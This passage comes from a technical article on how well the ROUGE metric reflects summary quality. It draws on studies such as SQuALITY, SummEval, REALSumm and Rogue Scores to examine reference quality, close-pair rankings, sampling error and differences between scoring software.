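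Wang and colleagues calculated what percentage of distinct n-grams two answers share, on average.

| Pair of answers | Unigrams | Bigrams | Trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| About different stories | 19.7 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Same story, different questions | 27.4 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Same question | 33.4 | 8.7 | 2.3 |

More than half of the 33.4% overlap also appears between answers about unrelated stories. Another 7.7 points come from writing about the same story, presumably in large part from its names and objects. Only 6.0 points come from answering the same question. Answers to the same question share three times as many bigrams as answers about different stories, a larger relative gap than for single words, but over 90% of their bigrams still differ. ROUGE would probably show even more overlap between unrelated answers, because it counts every matching "the", while these percentages count each distinct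 word once.

### The scores beside the ratings

Wang and colleagues also trained several summarisers on the dataset and had four of the freelancers rate two of them. The first, BART, a language model with 340 million parameters, could process only the first 1,024 tokens of a story, about a fifth of it. The second used the same model but first retrieved the sentences most relevant to the question from anywhere in the story. For each of 100 questions, drawn from 20 stories, three raters saw two machine answers and one human answer side by side, without knowing which was which. They scored each answer from 1 to 100 on correctness, coverage (how much of the story's relevant information it contained) and overall quality.

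| Writer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Correctness | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 40.2 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 34.8 | 15.6 | 18.1 |
| BART with retrieval | 41.5 | 11.4 | 21.0 | 45.4 | 24.3 | 27.9 |
| People | 46.6 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.3 |

All three ROUGE measures rank the writers correctly, but the gaps between their scores are badly out of proportion to the differences in quality. The human writers' overall rating was five times BART's, while their ROUGE-L score was only 9% higher. ROUGE should be best at measuring shared content, yet a rise in coverage from 16 to 89 corresponds to a gain of just 1.9 points on ROUGE-L and 6.4 on ROUGE-1.

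The comparison understates the human scores, though probably only slightly. Each summary is scored against its best-matching reference, and the machine summaries had four references to match while each human summary had only the other three. For BART with retrieval, the best of the four references gave a ROUGE-L 2.2 points above the average of the four. If a summary's four scores are normally distributed, the fourth reference accounts for a little under a fifth of that gain. With a fourth reference, the human score would then rise from 22.7 to about 23.1.

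### A high floor and a low ceiling

An invented example shows why such different summaries get such similar scores. Suppose the candidate and the reference each have 120 common words and 120 content words, and 90 of the common words match whatever the candidate is about. A content word matches only if the candidate makes the same point as the reference and uses the same word. Suppose also that writers making the same point choose the same word half the time.

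| Share of the reference's points in the candidate | Common-word matches | Content-word matches | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 37.5 |
| A tenth | 90 | 6 | 40.0 |
| Half | 90 | 30 | 50.0 |
| All | 90 | 60 | 62.5 |

In this example, a candidate that covers none of the reference's points scores 37.5, and only a writer who happened to choose exactly the same points as the reference would score 62.5. A careful writer might include half of the reference's points, along with others that are just as important, and score 50. A system that includes only a tenth of the reference's points scores 40. Two good systems that include 50% and 55% of them would be 1.25 points apart.

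How low a failing model scores depends on the dataset and the measure. Wang and colleagues trained a third model, LED, which could read the whole story but generally produced long, repeated sentences. Its ROUGE-L was 17.7, only five points below the human score. The failure was much clearer in ROUGE-1, where LED scored 27.7 and the human summaries scored 46.6.

*ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) tested an even cruder summariser, which copied a random passage from the source. It reported the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. On SQuALITY, a random passage of 120 words scored 10.5, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 22.6 and people scored 23.6. The random passage did poorly partly because it was about half as long as a typical reference. BART, whose answers earned 18 out of 100, scores about 20.6 when its published results are combined in the same way. That is about two points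 below GPT-4, although the two studies used test sets of different sizes.

On GovReport, 500 consecutive words from a random place in the report scored 22.6, more than ChatGPT, which scored 21.3 but could then read less than half of an average report. GPT-4 scored 26.3, and CoLT5, a model trained on GovReport's own summaries, scored 41.0. Shaham and colleagues suggest that models without such training cannot learn the nuances and artefacts of each dataset. Scores on GovReport therefore vary much more when they include a system that has learned how its summaries usually read than they do on SQuALITY, where everyone words their answers freely and the range is narrow.

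On open-ended questions, a trivial baseline can get a ROUGE score almost as high as a human answer's. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) used ELI5, a set of questions and answers from Reddit with about 12 human answers per question.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
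| The study's own system | 24.4 |

The system outscored the human answer, yet when volunteers compared the two, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Part of the gap in scores is specific to Reddit, where people can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them. Reddit answers also lack the common source that summaries of the same text share. The result shows that when human answers score low, a system can outscore them with answers that readers like less, but it does not measure summarisation.

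### The highest score a summary can reach

Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, asked how high an extractive summary could score. A program that could see the reference picked sentences from the source to maximise the score within a length limit. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so no known method is both fast and certain to find it for every document. Schluter therefore used both an exact solver and a quick method that adds one sentence at a time, and the two gave similar results. The table gives the higher of the two scores, measured as recall.

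| Dataset | Length limit | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2004, sets of news articles | about 100 words | 50.5 | 19.6 |
| Wikipedia articles | 335 words | 64.1 | 27.8 |
| European Court of Human Rights judgments | 805 words | 84.2 | 57.3 |

For DUC 2004, Schluter also scored each human summary against the other three, and the averages were 39.9 on ROUGE-1 and 9.4 on ROUGE-2. Sentences copied with the reference in view scored more than ten points above the human average on ROUGE-1 and twice as high on ROUGE-2. The human average is only loosely a ceiling, because it is roughly what a good writer gets without knowing the reference. A system can exceed it by imitating how the references are written, without writing better summaries.

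Schluter adds that a score of 100 is impossible when the evaluation averages over several different references, since no text can match them all. SQuALITY instead uses the score from the best-matching reference, so a copy of any one reference would score 100. A writer who has not seen the references could not realistically reach that score.

The court judgments suggest that long documents don't always produce low scores. Schluter found that ROUGE tends to rise with the summary length limit, even when the documents are also much longer. Length alone can raise the score, and court summaries may also stay close to the formal wording of the judgments. A high score on long summaries therefore doesn't prove that they agree closely on content.

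Human summaries of short texts also have low overlap scores. *References Matter* scored each human summary against the others for the same text and found an average ROUGE-L of 28.5 on the news articles of SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum, which covers 12 genres, and 24.9 on the very short summaries of DUC 2004. SQuALITY's 22.7 is lower than all three, even though it takes the best match among the references, which gives a higher score than averaging over them as the other figures do.

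### Why pooling makes the correlation look better

Wang and colleagues computed Pearson's r between the ROUGE scores and overall ratings of individual summaries, because the averages in SQuALITY do not show whether the better of two summaries gets the higher ROUGE score. They did this for machine and human summaries separately, then for all of them together.

| Measure | 200 machine summaries | 100 human summaries | All 300 |
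|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

None of the correlations within either group differs significantly from zero, but all the pooled ones do. The pooled correlations are higher because of the gap between the two groups, much as one bad system produced a high Pearson's r in the invented example of four systems. Human summaries are rated far above the overall average of about 46 and tend to score a little above the average ROUGE-L of about 21.5, while machine summaries tend to fall below both averages. This difference makes the pooled correlation positive even if ROUGE-L has no relation to quality within either group.

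The pooled figure of 0.48 shows that ROUGE-L can often distinguish a person's answer from one by BART. Raters scored those more than 60 points apart, so anyone reading the answers could tell them apart without the metric. The relevant figure for a researcher comparing two machine summaries is −0.03.

That figure comes from only two weak systems and 100 questions. With 200 summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.11, which rules out a strong correlation but not a weak one. The interval for human summaries is wider, from −0.06 to 0.33. Both intervals treat every summary as independent, but many are about the same story, so the real uncertainty is greater. The human ratings also bunch near the top of the scale, leaving little variation for any measure to track. The correlation also mixes long plot summaries with shorter answers, whose typical ROUGE scores probably differ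 for reasons unrelated to quality. BERTScore did no better within the groups, so at least some of the difficulty comes from the data rather than from counting words.

### Adding more references

In SQuALITY, Wang and colleagues found that the scores' correlations with human ratings stayed much the same however many of the four references they used, even though several references should be fairer to a good summary that differs from one person's choices. Their explanation is that a summary's best score is close to its average score across the references. A further reference also raises nearly every summary's score, and a correlation changes only if some summaries gain more than others. The correlations were near zero to begin with, so this is a weak test of what extra references could do for a measure that already worked moderately well.

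*References Matter* offers a broader test, though on short texts. The researchers drew references at random from SummEval, which has 11 per article, ranked 20 systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. With one reference per article, the ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly to moderately with one another. Some pairs of rankings had a negative Kendall's tau, so choosing different but equally acceptable references could reverse much of the ranking. Rankings became steadier with more references. When each summary was scored against its best-matching reference, ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging scores over the references worked better than taking the best match.

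The study also compared the scores with human ratings of individual summaries, because a stable ranking can still be wrong. On the SummEval outputs, from 16 systems that predate large language models, agreement between scores and ratings rose consistently as references were added. On GUMSum, with outputs from four language models, extra references made no difference or slightly reduced agreement, probably because the models' summaries were already as good as the references. Raters gave Claude 3.5 an average of 4.26 out of 5 for relevance and the human summaries 4.22. At that level, closer resemblance to the references no longer implies higher quality. The GUMSum sample was small, however, with only four systems of similar quality and 48 documents.

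*Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) reports a more encouraging result from a cheaper method, which uses a language model to paraphrase the existing references. This substantially improved agreement between automatic measures and human judges on several text-generation benchmarks, including Chinese-to-English translation. The method suits translation well because good translations of a text share the same content and differ only in wording. Good summaries can also differ in content, so a paraphrased reference would help a candidate that says "judo" where the reference says "self-defense", but not one that mentions identity cards when the reference leaves them out.

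Human references for long texts are expensive. SQuALITY's writers spent 40 to 120 minutes on each story, including 20 to 40 minutes of reading. Each summary cost about $6, even with the reading time spread over five summaries. Five to ten references for a government report nearly twice as long would cost far more, and nobody has shown that five to ten would be enough.

### Replacing poor references

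The quality of references matters as well as their number. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate news summaries by ten language models alongside the datasets' own references. Most models scored higher than the references. On XSum, raters judged only 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

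ROUGE-L's ranking of systems agreed more closely with human ratings of relevance when the references were better. Tau was 0.72 on CNN/DailyMail, which has the better references, and 0.30 on XSum. For faithfulness on XSum, tau was −0.27, so systems with a higher ROUGE-L tended to be less faithful to the article.

Zhang and colleagues then hired six freelance writers to produce new summaries of about 50 words each. Raters scored these far above the old references. When the researchers recalculated ROUGE-L on XSum with the new summaries, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. This is good evidence that bad references caused part of the earlier failure, but the researchers tested only one measure, on one dataset, for one quality.

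Even a good reference can differ in style from the summary being scored. The freelancers paraphrased heavily, copying about two words in a row on average, while the tuned GPT-3 copied about 12. A separate group of annotators liked the two sets of summaries equally well overall. A ROUGE score against the freelancers' versions would still depend partly on wording that didn't affect the annotators' overall preference.

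Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) tested how worse references affect ROUGE on long documents in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*. They used existing human ratings of 12 systems on 18 arXiv and 18 GovReport documents. With the original references, ROUGE-1's ranking of the systems closely matched the ranking from human ratings of relevance, meaning whether a summary contains the main ideas of the source. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.88 for arXiv and 0.92 for GovReport. The agreement fell as the researchers replaced more of the arXiv references with three random sentences from the source paper.

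Those two correlations strongly support ROUGE, and they were obtained with only one reference per document. They do not contradict SQuALITY's near-zero figures, because they compare the averages of 12 systems rather than individual summaries. They also suggest that the faults Koh and colleagues found in arXiv's references did not stop ROUGE-1 from ranking those systems well. ROUGE-2's correlation was only 0.52 on arXiv, against 0.91 on GovReport.

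Some researchers now use language models to write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does this because the models' summaries are better than the datasets' own and because a model can write hundreds in a few hours, while a freelancer needs about 15 minutes for one. The score then measures how closely a summary resembles that model's. *References Matter* found that language models' summaries vary less than people's, so such references may favour systems that write like the model that produced them. For a 9,000-token report, someone would also have to check the model's summary against the source, which is much of the work automatic scoring is meant to avoid.

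## Whether a small ROUGE difference means anything

Most new summarisers beat the previous ones by very little. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent conference papers and found an average reported gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. A high correlation between ROUGE and human judges doesn't justify trusting such gains, because most of the pairs of systems used to calculate the correlation are much further apart than half a point.

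### Easy pairs and close pairs

Six invented systems show how this happens.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44.4 | 4.1 |
| B | 44.2 | 4.3 |
| C | 44.0 | 4.2 |
| D | 39.0 | 3.4 |
| E | 36.3 | 2.9 |
| F | 36.0 | 2.6 |

Six systems make 15 pairs. ROUGE and the judges disagree on only two of them, A against B and A against C, so Kendall's tau is (13 − 2) ÷ 15 = 0.73. But only four pairs are within half a ROUGE point of each other, the three among A, B and C, and E against F. ROUGE gets two of those right and two wrong, for a tau of 0. The other eleven pairs are at least 2.7 points apart, and ROUGE orders them all correctly, which raises the overall tau to 0.73 but doesn't help a researcher choose between A and B.

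### Scoring only the close pairs

Deutsch and colleagues ran this test on two sets of human judgments, both for summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. SummEval has relevance ratings for 16 systems. REALSumm has 25 systems, and its judges checked how much of the reference's content each summary contained.

They first changed how they calculated the ROUGE averages. Earlier studies had averaged over the 100 judged articles, but papers report averages over the whole test set of 11,490. Using the whole set reduced the variance of the averages by about 99%, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of documents, and made the ROUGE rankings almost perfectly repeatable. They then calculated tau twice, once for all pairs of systems and once for pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by no more than 0.5 points.

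| Dataset | Systems | Pairs | Tau, all pairs | Tau, pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 120 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 25 | 300 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

About a fifth of the SummEval pairs, or roughly 24, were that close. A tau of 0.08 means ROUGE ordered about 13 of them as the judges did and 11 the other way round, hardly better than chance. The overall figure for REALSumm is higher because its systems form a low, a middle and a high group about five points apart, and any pair from two different groups is easy to order. BERTScore also did worse on close pairs, though it kept more of its accuracy. On SummEval its tau was 0.77 for all pairs and 0.42 for the closest fifth.

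Deutsch and colleagues warn that these are only the best available estimates. One reason is that there are only 24 close pairs. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.08 would run from about −0.3 to 0.5, but the true interval is wider because the same systems appear in several pairs. The human rankings are also noisy. When the researchers ranked the systems by human score on two random samples of 100 articles, the two rankings agreed with a tau of only 0.8 to 0.85. A tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten changes order, or 12 of the 120 on SummEval, and most of those are probably pairs of similar quality. Even a perfect metric would therefore score well below 1 on the close pairs.

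When two systems differ by 5 to 10 ROUGE points, the order of their scores usually matches human judges' ranking of the systems. A long series of small gains therefore probably reflects real progress, even if many of the single gains do not. For example, ten successive gains of half a point add up to five points. This reasoning holds only if all ten papers computed ROUGE in the same way and their gains came from better quality rather than something else, such as longer summaries.

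### Thirteen systems within two points

*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) compared systems with similar ROUGE scores, although that was not its aim. Five judges rated each of 13 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. On the full test set, all 13 systems scored between 39.5 and 41.6 on ROUGE-1. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 40.2, higher than five of the systems.

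The table shows how ROUGE-1 correlated with the ratings when the researchers used one reference per article.

| Quality | r, all 13 | Tau, all 13 | Tau, 10 abstractive | Tau, 3 extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Consistency | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Fluency | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Coherence | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

ROUGE-1 agreed with all four qualities about equally, although a measure of shared content should track relevance best. The four ratings were probably correlated, so slight agreement with one meant slight agreement with all. The higher figures for extractive systems fit ROUGE's origins in the DUC contests, but three systems give only three pairs to compare. Using five or ten references did not improve agreement.

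Kryściński and colleagues also read 200 summaries by randomly chosen abstractive systems and found factual problems in 60. With factual problems this common, a two-point range in ROUGE-1 scores is little help in choosing the safest system.

### More judgments, and a different standard

The weakness of both studies is that they use only 100 articles. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) collected human judgments of 12 strong systems' summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. The researchers split each reference into short facts, such as "Oscar is Brazilian", and crowd workers marked which facts each summary contained. A summary's human score is the share of these facts it contains. Such yes-or-no decisions are easier to agree on than ratings from 1 to 5, and the workers did agree more than those in earlier collections.

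Liu and colleagues sorted the 66 pairs of systems into six groups of 11 by the difference in human score and calculated tau for each group. They used ROUGE recall, which suits the human score because that score is also a kind of recall.

| Difference in human score | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| Second | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
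| Third | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Fifth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Largest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results are much better for ROUGE. The systems in the first group differ by less than 0.8 percentage points in the share of facts their summaries contain, so they are practically tied and their order matters little. ROUGE-L leads ROUGE-1 in that group by only two correctly ordered pairs. In the second group, the differences are between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, and ROUGE-L already orders 10 of the 11 pairs correctly.

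This test is easier than the one on SummEval and REALSumm, since a researcher knows the difference in ROUGE but not the difference in human score. But the averages that Liu and colleagues published also allow the harder test. In 15 of their 66 pairs, the two ROUGE-1 F1 scores are within 0.5 points of each other. F1 orders eight of these pairs the same way as the human score and seven the opposite way, for a tau of 0.07, almost exactly the same as on SummEval.

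Length explains much of this failure. Unlike the plain human score, F1 penalises long summaries. The systems GSum and GLOBAL score 45.5 and 45.2 on ROUGE-1, but GSum's summaries contain 44% of the reference's facts, compared with 36% for GLOBAL's, and are 40% longer. Liu and colleagues also provide a human score that penalises summaries longer than the reference. F1 orders 12 of the 15 close pairs the same way as that score, for a tau of 0.6.

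A half-point gain in F1 may therefore be informative if the reader wants the reference's content in few words, which is what F1 rewards. But fifteen overlapping pairs are not much evidence, and the researchers had used the same judgments to set the strength of the length penalty. REALSumm's human score also measures how much of the reference a summary contains, so its tau of 0.0 may partly reflect the same mismatch.

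The results above measure agreement with the reference. On 100 of the articles, Liu and colleagues also asked workers to rate each summary from 1 to 5. When workers compared the summaries with the reference, ROUGE-1 F1 ranked the 12 systems much as they did, with a tau of 0.84. When they compared the summaries with the article, tau was −0.21. Ratings against the article are closer to what a reader cares about, but the systems' averages on them correlated at 0.88 with summary length and at 0.93 with ratings that workers gave without seeing the article.

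Human evaluation cannot easily settle small differences either. Liu and colleagues estimated that a study using 100 articles would detect a real difference between two systems one to two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall only about one time in five. With 500 articles, it would detect the difference about half the time. Most human evaluations in recent papers used 50 to 100 articles.

### When the measures disagree with each other

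Without human judgments, we can still check whether different metrics prefer the same summaries. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) pointed out that the human judgments used to validate most metrics came from old contests, whose best systems had since become baselines. It was unknown how the metrics behaved on better summaries.

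Peyrard created better-scoring summaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines sentences from the source articles and keeps the highest-scoring combinations. It optimised five metrics in turn on news topics from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC. Of about 1,760 summaries per topic, Peyrard kept the roughly 102 that beat a standard extractive baseline on at least one metric. The table compares ROUGE-2 with three other metrics on the contest entries and on these top summaries.

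| ROUGE-2 compared with | Tau, contest entries | Tau, top summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-WE, which also gives credit for similar words | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| JS-2, which compares how often each bigram occurs | 0.89 | 0.28 |

Peyrard concluded that metrics disagree in the scoring range where modern systems operate. The next year, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) accepted the results but not the explanation in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They repeated the experiment with TAC and CNN/DailyMail and divided each document's summaries into a low, a middle and a top third of the scoring range. On TAC, the tau between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore was 0.66 across all summaries, but only 0.24, 0.38 and 0.33 within the three thirds. Metrics therefore disagree about any set of summaries with similar scores, whether those scores are high or low.

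Peyrard's selection rule probably also lowered the correlations. A summary with a poor ROUGE-2 score could enter the top set only by scoring well on some other metric, so the set contained many summaries on which the metrics disagreed. Bhandari and colleagues instead sorted summaries by their average over all the metrics. In the top third, they found a tau of 0.49 between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and none of their correlations was close to negative. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the study left out correlations that were not statistically significant.

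On the narrower explanation, ROUGE is less reliable for comparing systems that are close together, as strong systems tend to be, but it does not get worse as systems improve. Neither study had human ratings of these generated summaries, so neither could establish which metric was right.

In the reply, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L also agreed strongly even within the narrow ranges, with a tau of 0.82 to 0.85 on TAC. A new system's half-point gain on both is therefore little more evidence of improvement than the same gain on one.

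### Which documents are in the test set

A system's average score depends on the documents in the test set. If scores for single documents have a standard deviation of s, the average over n documents has a standard error of s ÷ √n. Roughly two times in three, the average will be within one standard error of what the system would average over an unlimited supply of similar documents.

Yang and Wan (2022), in *Investigating Metric Diversity for Evaluating Long Document Summarisation*, re-evaluated five systems from LongSumm, a contest in summarising scientific papers in up to 600 words. The reference summaries were blog posts about the papers. The official test set had only 22 documents. Yang and Wan instead drew ten random samples of 22 from the contest's public data and averaged the results. Each system's average ROUGE-1 score had a standard deviation of between 1.6 and 2.5 points across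 the samples.

Multiplying by √22 gives a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points for single documents. The estimate is rough because the samples can share documents. A standard deviation of 9 points gives the following standard errors.

| Documents in the test set | Standard error of average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 22 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 0.5 |
| 11,490 | 0.08 |

The standard error of the difference between two systems depends on how strongly their scores on the same documents correlate. At a correlation of 0.5, it equals the standard error of a single system's average. A half-point gain is then only a quarter of a standard error on LongSumm's official test set, about one standard error on 300 documents (the sample size Shen and Guo used in 2026), and about six on CNN/DailyMail. Significance tests can therefore rule out chance as the cause of a small gain on a large news test set, but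 the near-zero taus on SummEval and REALSumm are for such gains, so a repeatable gain in ROUGE may not mean better summaries.

The rankings in the LongSumm re-evaluation did change. The table gives ROUGE-L F1, with the standard deviation over the ten samples in brackets.

| System | Type | Published | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | extractive | 22.6 | 16.1 (1.1) |
| SummaRuNNer | extractive | 21.4 | 17.7 (1.6) |
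| BERTSum-Multi | extractive | 20.3 | 16.4 (0.9) |
| Bigbird-Pegasus | abstractive | 20.2 | 15.5 (0.6) |
| BART | abstractive | 6.2 | 18.5 (1.1) |

DGCNN fell from first place to fourth, and BART rose from last to first. Yang and Wan suspect that the choice of test documents accounts for part of BART's change. That choice can explain why the three extractive systems changed order, since they are within 1.6 points of each other in the new results, but not why BART rose 12 points, about eleven times its standard deviation, or why all the others fell four to six points. The re-evaluation used different documents from those in the contest and reran the systems from their public code, and something in that process must have made a large difference. Yang and Wan report statistically significant differences between systems only for BERTScore and METEOR, a translation metric that also matches synonyms.

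They also reduced each reference to its common words, such as "the" and "of", and scored the resulting lists. These reached 49.6 on ROUGE-1 and 14.8 on ROUGE-2, higher than any of the five systems. No real system could match every common word in a reference it has not seen, but common words account for so much of the possible score that a slightly better match on them could easily produce a half-point gain.

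The correlation between ROUGE and human judgements has sampling error too. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimated this error by bootstrapping. They drew new datasets at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the correlation each time. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, resampling the 100 judged articles gives a 95% interval for tau from −0.09 to 0.84. Even that interval is too narrow, because the 16 systems are also a sample of the systems someone might want to compare. In a simulation with another metric on SummEval, intervals from resampling only the articles contained the correlation for new systems and articles 70% of the time. Resampling both systems and articles raised this to 98%.

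### Which software computed the score

Papers often copy the scores of earlier systems from the papers that introduced those systems, but the comparison is valid only if everyone computed ROUGE the same way. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 machine learning papers that report ROUGE and found that only 20% gave enough information to repeat the calculation. Only 5% listed their settings, and 6% reported a significance test or bootstrapping.

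Grusky measured the effect of the settings by scoring the same summaries, the first three sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles, in different ways. The score changes are relative to the original ROUGE program with its default settings.

| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming, so that "cuts" matches "cutting" | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Removing common words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
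| Not splitting the summary into sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| Reporting recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| For comparison: average gap between the top five models | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Stemming alone changes a ROUGE-1 score by more than three times the average gap between leading models, and Grusky suspects that about half of published scores use it. The published ROUGE-1 scores of two well-known models, BART and PEGASUS, are 44.16 and 44.17, but according to Grusky, PEGASUS's score includes stemming and BART's apparently does not. The effect on this pair may be small. When Liu and colleagues scored both models themselves, BART was ahead by only 0.24 points, though the summaries they scored may differ from those in the original papers.

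Grusky also tested 17 unofficial ROUGE packages against the original program, and only one always gave the same scores. Among papers that named their software, 76% named a package with errors. The test counted any deviation as an error, however small, so this figure doesn't show how many papers' scores are badly wrong. One widely used Google package scores ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 correctly without stemming, but with stemming it gets ROUGE-1 wrong for 14% of individual summaries and ROUGE-2 wrong for 6%. Grusky also raised the three-sentence baseline's ROUGE-1 score from 40.3 to 73.9, far above the best real model's 47.8, by choosing a faulty package and favourable settings.

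*CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating text about cited papers, reports that its baselines gained about three points on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L when the ROUGE package was changed, mainly because one package stems words by default and the other doesn't. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) reproduced only one published result to within half a point, even though the models were public. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) had more success, matching most published scores for summarising several documents at once, though a few differed by up to about three points.

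These problems affect comparisons between papers much more than comparisons within one. If researchers score every system with the same software, most settings raise or lower all the scores together. But a half-point gain over a score copied from another paper may be due entirely to a different default setting.

### From news to long documents

The close-pair tests all used short news summaries, mostly by systems from before large language models. Their general lesson also applies to long documents, since easy pairs raise a correlation whatever the document length, but the particular numbers may not. These studies don't show that a half-point difference in ROUGE means the same for 600-word summaries of government reports as for 60-word news summaries.

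Gigant and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.88 and 0.92 for ROUGE-1 on long documents, but these don't establish whether a small ROUGE difference means anything. If ROUGE swapped the first of their 12 systems with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the ranking, it would get six neighbouring pairs wrong and the Spearman correlation would still be 0.96.

Small ROUGE differences are harder to interpret for long documents, partly because the test sets are often smaller, which makes the averages less certain. Bhandari and colleagues also found that metrics agreed less with each other when the references were more abstractive, as many references for long documents are. Outside news, metrics can even get the overall ranking of systems wrong. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) examined systems that summarise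 sets of medical studies and found that, in many cases, the metrics ranked them in the opposite order to human evaluators.

Small ROUGE differences on long documents are sometimes meaningful. In SQuALITY, BART with retrieval scored only 0.2 points higher than plain BART on ROUGE-L. Human raters also preferred it, but they had to read the stories and the answers to decide.

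## Human ratings of long-document summaries

*How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that ROUGE works on long documents. Three annotators read 408 machine-written summaries of scientific papers and government reports, and separately judged how much important content each summary contained and whether its sentences were true to the source. ROUGE-1 tracked the content ratings better than any of the 13 other metrics in the study, but no version of ROUGE tracked the ratings for truth.

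### Twelve summarisers per dataset

Koh and colleagues trained 12 summarisers on arXiv's reference summaries and 12 on GovReport's. Half used BART and half used PEGASUS, a similar model with pretraining designed for summarisation. The summarisers also differed in which part of a document they could read and how much of it (about 1,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens).

"Lead" versions were given the opening of the document, while "oracle" versions were given sentences that a program had picked from anywhere in it to maximise ROUGE-2 overlap with the reference summary. A real summariser could not do this because it would need the reference summary first. But many systems of the time trained a sentence picker to maximise ROUGE, and the oracle versions show what such a system would write if its picker were perfect.

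A summariser that reads only the opening of a long document misses much of the content behind the reference summary. Annotators traced the sentences in a sample of reference summaries back to the source documents and found that the first 1,000 tokens lacked about 80% of the content the references drew on, the first 4,000 about 40% and the first 8,000 about 20%.

The researchers collected ratings for all 12 summaries of each of 17 documents per dataset, or 204 summaries per dataset and 4,190 sentences in all. The three annotators were an experienced finance professional and two doctoral students in public health and computer science. Relevance was the percentage of the reference's main ideas that the summary contained. Factual consistency was the percentage of the summary's sentences that agreed with the source. Agreement between the annotators was moderate. For factual errors, 84% of individual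 judgments matched the majority.

### What ROUGE-1 tracked

The table gives Pearson's r between some of the metrics and the average ratings of individual summaries. BARTScore is the probability that BART, here trained on the same dataset, assigns to the words of a summary given the source. SummaC uses a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

| Metric | Relevance, arXiv | Relevance, GovReport | Consistency, arXiv | Consistency, GovReport |
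|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| METEOR | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| BARTScore | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SummaC | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

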